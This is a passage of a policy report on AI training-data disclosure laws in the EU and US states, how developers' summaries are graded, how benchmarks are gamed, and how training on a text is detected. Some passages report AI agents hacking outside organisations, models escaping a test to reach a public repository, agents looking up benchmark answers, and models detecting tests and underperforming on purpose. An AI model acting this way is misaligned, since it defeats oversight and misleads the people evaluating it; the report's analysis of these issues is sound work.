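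SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The report must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include the cause. The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a model breaks into another company's computers during a test, as several did in 2026, the incident might not meet any part of the definition.

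California's rules also cover internal use, however, whereas the EU's public summary is due only when a developer puts a model on the market. Large developers have to send the emergency office regular, confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised information about incidents once a year.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and follows a similar approach. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

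Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits, which start in 2028, could make developers' safety reports more reliable, but they won't show where an ability came from unless developers have to document that.

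### Federal bills and pressure on the states

The US has no federal law that requires AI developers in general to explain how their models gained their abilities. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would reveal part of the answer, mostly to the government or to people with a legal claim:

- The TRAIN Act would let copyright holders obtain a subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained on their work.
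- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Energy Department ask for a model's training data, code, parameters and details of its training.
- Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, describes a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on September 24, 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

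The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would help regulators most in tracing where a model's ability came from, because with the data, code and parameters they could run some of the necessary experiments themselves. But the bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

Other politicians want to override the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add one to the annual defence bill failed later that year. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that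 would override conflicting state rules. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass a law replacing state AI rules that it considers too burdensome.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. In early December 2026, SB 53 was still in force and New York had opened registration under the RAISE Act. Whether the state laws survive matters less for disclosure of where capabilities come from than for AI safety reporting in general, because the laws require so little information about those origins. A single federal standard that included the missing items could improve on them. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, Americans would lose the one public description of training data that US law now requires.

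### The first EU enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, test models, order developers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine developers for breaking the rules, refusing access to a model, or giving false, incomplete or misleading answers.

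The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, explains that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, describes two groups of questions:

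- Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.
- More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. They included developers that hadn't published a training-content summary or hadn't answered informal questions.

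None of these reported questions was about where a model's capabilities come from. They do show that the Commission is treating missing summaries as a compliance problem, which is a separate issue from how complete the published summaries are.

In September, the Commission still hadn't confirmed whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent the companies requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

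The investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models still in testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that developers must manage systemic risk from the start of a large pre-training run until the model is retired. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori pointed out that the Act regulates products and relies on concepts such as "placing on the market". It is therefore unclear how the AI Office can use its powers on an unreleased model. If the Commission is right, regulators could ask, before a model is released, how a dangerous ability arose, but the public summary would still come only at release.

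The AI Office also depends on developers to report incidents. Soares writes that, by the Commission's admission, OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A unit that small can't investigate the origin of every important ability in every model, so it will have to choose a few cases or ask developers to do the work.

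### The laws compared

Nothing in this table requires developers to measure how much a dataset, teacher model or scaffold contributed to an ability. "Partly" means developers must provide related information but could comply without giving a direct answer. The second column combines the technical file with the extra documents for models with systemic risk, including those in the voluntary code.

| Item | EU public summary | EU documents for regulators | California AB 2013 | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 |
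|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Yes, but not the mix or the smaller public datasets | Yes, including how the developer selected the data | Yes, as a "high-level summary" | No |
| Teacher models | Yes, by name if they are on the market | Partly, through the description of training data and methods | Partly: whether the developer used synthetic data generation, but not which model produced the data | No |
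| Train-test overlap | No | Partly: the sources of training and test data, but not the overlap between them | No | No |
| Intended or unintended abilities | No | Partly: what the developer designed the model to optimise for, and what it can do | Partly: how the data furthers the system's intended purpose | Partly: intended uses and catastrophic risks, but not whether the developer intended an ability |
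| Role of scaffolds | No | Partly: how software components fit together, and tests with realistic tools | No | No |

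## How complete and clear existing documentation is

The EU's form calls for more detail about training data than California's law does, but how much readers learn depends on what developers write. OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra September 2, 2026, the day before it released the model in the EU. OpenAI completed every section, so any gaps are in its answers.

### OpenAI's answers for GPT-6 Astra

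OpenAI ticked the top size range for all four kinds of data. These ranges have no upper limit, so "more than 10 trillion tokens" could mean 11 trillion or 100 trillion. Maynard compared 11 summaries in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* and found that SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, is in the same range for text as the leading commercial models.

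The form asks for the names of large public datasets. OpenAI named one, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but didn't specify which of the archive's many editions it used. It named no public dataset of images, audio or video. Perhaps none was big enough to pass the form's 3% threshold, but readers can't tell.

OpenAI was supposed to list the most relevant web domains for its own crawler, but instead gave categories such as patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". When asked whether it had licensed data from rights-holders, it ticked "Other" rather than "yes" or "no", and explained that its partnerships may include access to archives. It described private datasets from other companies as spanning "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

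OpenAI was more open about synthetic data. It named three earlier GPT models that generated some of it, though the word "including" before the names means the list may be incomplete. It didn't name the third-party models that also generated data, but it may have been allowed to omit them if they weren't general-purpose models on the market.

| Reader | What they learn about Astra | What they can't learn |
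|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The crawler's name and how to block it | Whether their site or books are in the data |
| ChatGPT user | That OpenAI may train on conversations, and where to opt out | Whether it used theirs |
| Business buyer | The main languages, and that the newest data is from August 2026 | Whether the data included the questions in the tests they rely on |
| Researcher | Three of the models that wrote training data | What each one taught Astra, and how much of the data it wrote |
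| Owner of another AI model | That some third-party models contributed | Whether theirs was one of them |
| Regulator | That OpenAI generated extra examples for reasoning and coding | Whether any of them were close to a dangerous ability |

The summary doesn't link the data to what Astra can do. OpenAI lists some of the data as serving purposes such as reasoning, coding, safety and office work, but doesn't report whether the data achieved them. The summary doesn't mention cybersecurity or biology.

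Comparing summaries doesn't help much either. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the same range for the amount of text data as Astra's summary, and also states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one. A reader couldn't tell from the two documents why Astra is the better model. OpenAI also states that Astra's answers about the types and quantities of data apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. Because the ranges have no upper limit, OpenAI could train a later version on several times as much data and leave those answers unchanged.

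### How researchers grade the summaries

Model documentation has long been patchy. Liang and colleagues studied 32,111 model pages on Hugging Face and found that only 44.2% of the models had a model card. Developers who wrote one filled in the training section more consistently than the sections on limitations, evaluation or environmental impact. But many of these models are adapted from other developers' models, so even a complete training section may describe only the adaptation.

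*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents the first method for grading the EU summaries. It breaks the form into 242 checks, with separate ones for whether the developer gives its name and whether it gives its contact details. Each check belongs to one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade.

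An evaluator scores each check 1, 0.5 (for a partial answer) or 0, then multiplies the score by a weight for the check's importance. A second evaluator reviews the scores. Only 28 of the 242 checks cover synthetic data and other sources, the topics most relevant to where abilities come from, while 84 cover general information and the document itself.

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The European Commission couldn't yet enforce the duty to publish them. They found summaries for four models from smaller developers: SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative, Bielik from the Polish project SpeakLeash, and Bria 3.2 from the image company Bria AI. They also graded a "data summary" that Microsoft had posted with its model Phi-4, although Microsoft hadn't labelled it as the summary the EU requires.

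Phi-4's document did worst. It scored 87% for transparency in its general presentation but only 4% on public datasets and 0% on crawled data. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

The published totals don't follow from the method as the paper describes it. Blankvoort and colleagues write that the overall score is the average of the section scores, but averaging the sections in their own table gives different results for usefulness:

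| Summary | Published usefulness score | Average of its section scores |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 97% | 94% |
| Bria 3.2 | 95% | 92% |
| SmolLM3 | 86% | 70% |
| Bielik | 71% | 83% |
| Phi-4 | 25% | 30% |

They probably pooled all the weighted points, which gives long sections more influence than short ones. Either approach is defensible. Apertus comes first and Phi-4 last in both columns, but SmolLM3 and Bielik swap places, so small differences between grades don't mean much.

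"Usefulness" here measures how well people can use the summary to enforce their rights, mainly over copyright and personal data. A developer could earn the top grade without explaining any of its model's abilities, because the form doesn't require this.

### The summaries since enforcement began

Most large developers published their training-content summaries only shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.5 summary July 29 and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) July 30. The AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group in Dublin, tracks these summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on August 7 that most earned about a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

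The group found that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those that named Common Crawl left out the edition. Without the edition, a publisher can't look up which of its pages the archive held. Some developers wrote that they "may" filter out illegal content, without making clear whether they did. Google published one summary for a family of models, even where the models differed significantly.

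The summaries were also hard to find, and there is no official register of them. OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its other model documents. The 11 summaries Maynard compared were in five different formats, and he had to extract one from the source code of a small web app.

By December 2, the number of summaries on the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page had risen to 80, of which the lab had graded 64. The lab also listed 46 models that it thought needed a summary but didn't seem to have one. Published summaries were about 63% of the combined total, down from about 66% in August. These percentages are rough because one summary can cover several models, but they suggest that developers are releasing models at least as fast as they document them.

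The 64 grades fall as follows:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Small, open projects received the highest grades, led by the French company Pleias, the Swiss Apertus models and OpenLLM France. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries, including Astra's, received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Seven of Anthropic's eight received a C and a D+, as did all three of Meta's. Google did slightly better on usefulness, with a C for both of its summaries. NVIDIA received a B for transparency on its Nemotron 3 models, which shows that a large company can earn a higher grade.

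The list of missing summaries is preliminary, and it probably includes some models it shouldn't and omits some it should include. It includes Writer's Palmyra X5, which was available in May 2025. If Writer was offering the model in the EU by then, it has until August 2027 to publish a summary. The list contains no Chinese models. In August, the group had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, but it still listed none from Alibaba or Moonshot as either published or missing. It also listed none from Cursor, so a customer who wants to trace Cursor's Composer 2 back to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would probably have no summary to read for either model.

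### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measure of openness, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover much more than training data, including computing power, test results and policies for users. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct the record, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. This edition, published in December 2025, is still the latest.

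The average score on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers disclose about their models and practices, was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. OpenAI scored 35.

The 17-point drop exaggerates how much individual companies changed. Nine companies appear in both editions, and Wan and colleagues give both years' scores for eight of them. The average for those eight fell by six points, from 53 to 47, which is about a third of the headline drop. Much of the rest came from changes in which companies the researchers scored. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Even for the eight companies, the two years' scores aren't directly comparable, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Fifty-five were new, and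 the researchers had made others stricter.

Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but it gave no figure for its 2025 model. Fewer companies also agreed to submit a report to the Index, 30% of those contacted compared with 74% a year earlier, according to the results page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that submitted one averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the researchers compiled themselves averaged 25. The score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into answering.

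Training data was the weakest area. Companies earned 15% of the points for describing their data's size, languages and subjects, and eight of the 13 earned none. Companies earned 31% of the points for explaining how they acquired their data, and only IBM disclosed the sources of its licensed data. The researchers wanted facts about the particular model. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* notes, for example, that Anthropic's account of how its web crawler behaves didn't identify the sources of Claude 4's training data.

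Two of the indicators come close to covering where a model's capabilities come from. The first covers which abilities a developer specifically aimed for in post-training, and seven of the 13 companies disclosed this. The others tended to list what their models were good at without making clear whether they had intended it. The second covers which earlier models a model was derived from, which seven companies also disclosed. A developer can therefore explain its intentions without revealing its data, and about half of these companies had already explained theirs voluntarily.

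Twelve of the 13 companies published test results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None of the 13 adequately disclosed train-test overlap, which is how much of the test data also appeared in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the developers they examined hadn't reported it either.

Wan and colleagues expected the EU summaries to raise scores in the next edition of the Index, and they had matched some of their indicators to the official form. The gain may be small, judging by OpenAI's summary for Astra. It gives the name of the crawler and explains how websites can opt out, as one indicator requires. But the Index also requires the five largest public datasets, and OpenAI named one.

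### The Californian statements

Developers' statements under California's AB 2013 are even less informative. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of OpenAI's systems together in fewer than 300 words. It gives the size of the data as "trillions of tokens", and its only sentence on synthetic data states that OpenAI uses it. OpenAI told the EU much more about Astra, including the names of a dataset and three teacher models. It had the same trade secrets to protect in both places, so it probably told the EU more because the EU asked more specific questions.

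The two documents also contain dates that are hard to reconcile. In the California document, OpenAI states that it began collecting data in about 2018. In the EU document, it states that collection of Astra's crawled data began in about March 2013, before the company existed. The earlier date may include pages that someone else had crawled, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either document.

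Anthropic's statement is longer and goes through the law's twelve items one by one. The law firm Goodwin compared it with OpenAI's in *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and found that neither company identified a specific dataset. Anthropic said it uses a web crawler, while OpenAI didn't explain how it collects public data.

Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* gives a harsher assessment. Anthropic gives the size of its data as "billions of tokens", which Johnston thinks is too low by a factor of at least 10,000, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. For the collection dates, Anthropic refers readers to its system cards, but Johnston found no such dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model. Asked whether the data includes aggregate consumer information, Anthropic answered that it may, to the extent that its sources contain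 it, which would be true of any dataset.

Johnston also relies on an AI-detection tool to argue that Claude wrote the statement. Even if it did, the missing answers are a more serious problem. Johnston concedes that Anthropic's statement may still be better than its peers'. xAI's statement is similarly vague.

Goodwin reported in mid-January that no other developers had published a statement, which would include Google. Goodwin seems to have missed at least one, Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), dated December 22. Inflection states that some of its data is "synthetic distilled data", an unusually direct admission of distillation, but doesn't name the teacher model in that passage.

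Developers gave very general answers to the law's question about how their data furthers a system's purpose. Inflection said its data supports its mission to build AI that combines emotional intelligence with raw intelligence, and OpenAI said data helps its systems "better understand human language and the world".

### What the scores measure

None of these scores measures whether a developer told the truth. Blankvoort and colleagues grade "correctness", but they judged it from the documents alone. SmolLM3, for example, lost marks because Hugging Face had entered the names of its teacher models in the wrong field. A developer that falsely denied using a crawler would score as well on that section as one that denied it truthfully.

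Blankvoort and colleagues used their own judgement to choose the weights, and they acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't test them with publishers, developers or regulators. They also counted the form's optional questions as compulsory, to reward developers who volunteer more. OpenAI could therefore lose marks for leaving out information that the law doesn't require, so its D+ doesn't mean that it broke the law.

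Developers that use fewer kinds of data can more easily score well for transparency. Bria AI reported that it trains only on licensed data, so it could answer "no" to the questions about public datasets, crawling, user data and synthetic data. It scored 100% for transparency on six of the eight sections. It doesn't have to name the rights-holders, so a reader may still know little about what the model learned from. The score is partly fair, because a clear "no" is all a publisher worried about crawling needs. But it doesn't mean Bria AI would be equally open if it had as many sources as OpenAI.

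Different measures can also give the same developer very different results. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of AI models for public offices, includes 21 questions about developers' transparency. Phi-4 tied for third place among 39 models, with 31 points out of 42, although its data summary received a D and an F from Blankvoort and colleagues. One probable reason is that *MÖVE* covers a developer's practices more broadly, while the other grades are for a single document. Apertus ranked first in both assessments among the models they had in common.

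IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in the 2025 Index, but none of the 80 EU summaries that the AI Accountability Lab has found comes from either company. The lab may have missed their summaries, or the companies may have been more willing to answer researchers' questions than to complete the EU's form.

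## How documentation is gamed and how false statements are caught

A half-answered question on a disclosure form can mean several things. The developer may not know the answer, or it may know and choose wording that gives away as little as possible. Gaming means meeting the letter of a reporting duty or a test in a way that defeats its purpose, while lying means stating something one knows to be false. A developer that publishes nothing when the law requires a document is simply breaking the rule. For the question of whether a coding test's problems were in the training data, the differences would look like this:

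| | What the developer publishes | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest gap | "We did not check for overlap" | Its records contain no check |
| Gaming | "We found no exact copies", knowing that the data contains reworded ones | Internal messages or results about the reworded copies |
| Lying | "We found no overlap", after finding some | The results of its check |
| Breach | Nothing, although a rule requires an answer | The missing document |

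Outsiders can usually recognise a breach, but not whether it was deliberate. A developer that honestly searched only for exact copies could publish the same sentence as one that knew about the reworded copies. Outsiders can still check whether a developer's gaps nearly always make it look better, which suggests gaming, since honest gaps should sometimes make it look worse. But proof of what a developer knew generally has to come from inside the company.

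### Late and missing documents

From August 2, 2025, the EU required developers to publish a summary of the training content for each new model, but the Commission couldn't enforce this rule for another year. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the rule took effect. In December, the campaign group Open Future found in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had each described the data behind their newest models in a few sentences, although all three had signed the EU's code of practice. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that month but didn't publish the model's summary until just before enforcement began.

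This looks more like a missed deadline than gaming. Much smaller developers had already published their summaries, so difficulty doesn't explain the delay well. Open Future suggested that the large companies were waiting for someone else to go first, or didn't want to show that they all train on roughly the same public data. It didn't report an explanation from the companies, so these motives are a guess.

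Developers also publish safety documents after a model is already in use. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that it publishes cards when a model becomes generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety pledge it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Both companies decided for themselves which releases needed a document. To show that either was gaming, a critic would need evidence that it called its model experimental or non-frontier to avoid the paperwork.

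A developer could also call a new model an update. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) warned that developers might do this to keep the August 2027 deadline for older models. OpenAI published separate summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that it hasn't done this for those models. Computing records could help expose a developer that did, since a small update shouldn't need a new pre-training run.

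The same article points out that developers could exploit an ambiguity in the EU form, which requires them to list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content they collected, "in a representative manner across all modalities". Open Future had proposed separate lists for text, images and video. A developer that makes one combined list can choose how to measure content. If it counts tokens, text-heavy sites could crowd out its image sources, and if it counts file sizes, video sites could crowd out its text sources. Either list could be accurate and still omit the data behind one of the model's main abilities.

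### Choosing which results to publish

The company Arena, formerly LMArena, runs a leaderboard that scores models by having people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

In April 2025, Meta launched an open model, Llama 4 Maverick, and advertised a score of 1417 on Arena's leaderboard, which put it in second place. Meta's announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which wasn't the version Meta had released for download. In a statement also reproduced by Willison, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model "to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting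 and emoticons, and that the standard version came 32nd when Arena tested it.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Arena hadn't expressly forbidden customised versions. Meta had also truthfully labelled the version it submitted, so it gamed the leaderboard without lying. The score still misled readers who took it as evidence about the model they could download. The fall to 32nd place exaggerates the difference in quality, though, because many models on the leaderboard had almost the same score.

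*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before launching Llama 4. Google had tested ten. Developers could publish only the score they liked best and keep the rest private. The paper discloses that several of its researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies.

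Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each has a true score of 1200, and the limited number of votes gives each measurement a typical random error of 10 points (one standard deviation):

| Variants tested | Expected score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |
| 50 | 1222 |

A developer that tested 27 variants could expect to advertise a 20-point improvement that didn't exist. If the leaderboard then collected as many new votes as it had during testing, the expected error would fall to 10 points and keep shrinking as more votes arrived.

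Variants usually differ in quality too, so some of the gain can be real. This is one of Arena's objections in *Feedback on Figure 7*, which argues that a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model. If the variants' true scores also typically varied by 10 points, the best of 27 would appear about 28 points better than average. About half of that lead would come from higher quality and half from luck.

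Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model twice. It scored 1069 under one name and 1052 under the other, with four models ranked in between. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but a developer exploits this noise when it publishes only its best score.

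The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. The paper's simulation is unreliable because its reported results conflict, with testing 10 variants adding about 100 points in one place and testing 20 adding about 50 in another. Arena estimates that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, which matches a random error of about 5 points per score. The margins in the paper's experiment imply an error of about 11 points, in which case testing 50 variants would add about 25 points. The 11-point and 25-point estimates could both be right for different numbers of votes, and either is large enough to change a close ranking.

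Arena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test several variants. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule requiring Arena to publish every score permanently. Arena first replied that it publishes scores only for models developers release, but Willison objected that this ignored the problem of choosing the winner from dozens of private tests.

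Access to the leaderboard's questions can help too. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the voting data. In their experiment, a model trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9% of contests on a related test, compared with 23.5% for one trained without Arena data. Arena pointed out that this test has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard could differ. Still, the experiment shows how a developer can improve at a test's usual style of question without seeing the test's questions.

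Developers can also choose test settings that favour their own model. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it compared the model's 90.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 86.4% for GPT-4. Gemini had drawn on 32 reasoned attempts at each question, while GPT-4 had answered after seeing five examples. GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% when both models used the five-example method, and Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% when both used 32 attempts. Google published all four figures in its technical report, so readers could find the fair comparisons, but the headline used the pair that showed Gemini's largest lead.

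Even the rules for marking answers can change a model's score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis raised the overall score of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, from 36 to 43 after it began to accept answers in the form "The best answer is A". The Decoder reports that Maverick gained only one point from the same change. Artificial Analysis was correcting its method, but a developer that could choose the marking rules might raise its score as much as it would by improving the model.

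### Test questions in the training data

Train-test overlap often starts by accident. Web crawlers collect public benchmarks along with the forum posts and translations that repeat them. A teacher model that has memorised the answers can also pass them on through synthetic data. Agents can also find answers during the test. In September 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified showed that some agents had looked up bug fixes in a project's later history, which the test environment still contained. The benchmark's maintainers then removed that history.

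Developers usually check whether test questions appear in the training data by searching for the same sequences of words, which misses reworded questions. Shuo Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a model with only 13 billion parameters on reworded MMLU questions. It scored about 86% on MMLU, close to GPT-4, and a standard search for matching words didn't detect the reworded questions.

A better check is to test models on new questions of the same kind. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 mathematics problems to match GSM-8K, the school mathematics benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many leading models did about as well on both. A gap like this suggests that a model learned the old test too closely, but it doesn't identify the data responsible. The comparison is fair only if the new questions are as difficult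 as the old ones.

Benchmark makers can put a canary string, a long random code, in every file. Developers can then filter out any page that contains it. If a model can complete the code, the code was almost certainly in its training data, though perhaps on a page that discussed the benchmark without giving the questions. The method fails if someone copies the questions without the code.

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because models had memorised fixes and because it found that many of the problems its models kept failing had faulty tests. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a benchmark from Scale AI that includes code from private companies and keeps a separate set of problems hidden.

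Models can also detect that they are being tested, for instance from artificial details in the task, and behave differently from how they would with a real user. A model might then appear safer than it is, or hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose. This makes even honestly reported results less reliable, and searching the training data for test questions wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Testing whether a model saw a text

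An outsider who doubts a developer's account of its training data can start by testing the model. Membership inference is a way to estimate whether a particular text was in the training data, usually by measuring how well the model predicts it. Researchers often report the chance that a method ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

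Many early successes at identifying training texts came from unfair comparisons. One benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from 2023 onwards as outside texts. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simple word-counting program, which used no AI model, learned to recognise how old an article was and so correctly identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones.

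For a fairer test, Wang and colleagues took copies of models saved partway through training and compared texts the models had already seen with texts that came later in the same shuffled data. They tried six methods of telling the two apart on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than guessing.

Stronger methods do work, but they need much more computation. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on different parts of a dataset to learn how training on a text changes a model's predictions. Their detection scores stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way. For one small model, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when it trained on half the data twice instead of all the data once. Repetition makes a text easier to detect,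 so a developer that used a book only once is less likely to be caught.

A method in *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) that needs fewer resources reached 0.74 and 0.77 on two larger Llama models, but only on one dataset. When set to wrongly flag 1% of texts outside the training data, it found 12.4% of the training texts for the smaller model. Suppose a publisher used it at this setting to check 10,000 articles, of which the developer had trained on 1,000. It would correctly flag about 124 articles and wrongly flag about 90, so about 42% of its flags would be wrong.

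A court would need to know this error rate, and for a commercial model nobody outside the company can measure it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains that measuring it would require training the same model without the text and checking how often the text still appeared to be training data. Comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts doesn't solve the problem, because other websites may quote the article and a model could learn its wording from those quotations rather than the original. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) adds that these methods often mistake texts similar to the training data for the training data itself. An accused developer could use such mistakes to discredit an auditor, even when the accusation was true.

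Zhang and colleagues describe better tests, one of which relies on chance. A publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article before posting it, and later checks how well the model predicts that number compared with the other possible ones. If the model never saw the number, the chance that it ranks among the top k of N possible numbers is at most:

k / N

If a publisher hides a random number in its text, chosen from a billion possibilities, and a model ranks that number among the 1,000 most likely, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. A publisher can also put a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, in its text. If the publisher has done neither, the best evidence that a model was trained on the text is that it reproduces a passage too long and distinctive to have come from chance or from scattered quotations.

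Tests for whether a model was trained on a particular text can confirm that the text or a copy of it was in the training data, but they can't show that it was absent, because a model can be trained on a text without memorizing it. They also provide no information about the rest of the data.

Similar methods can detect training on another model's outputs. Tom Sander and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on watermarked answers picks up traces of the watermark, which they could detect even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Without a watermark, the evidence is weaker. A model that introduces itself as ChatGPT may have been deliberately trained on ChatGPT's answers, or it may have learned this from the many ChatGPT answers on ordinary web pages. The other model's owner can search its logs for unusually large numbers of queries, but these don't prove that whoever collected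 the answers trained a model on them. None of these methods can rule out training on the outputs of additional models.

### Documents and insiders

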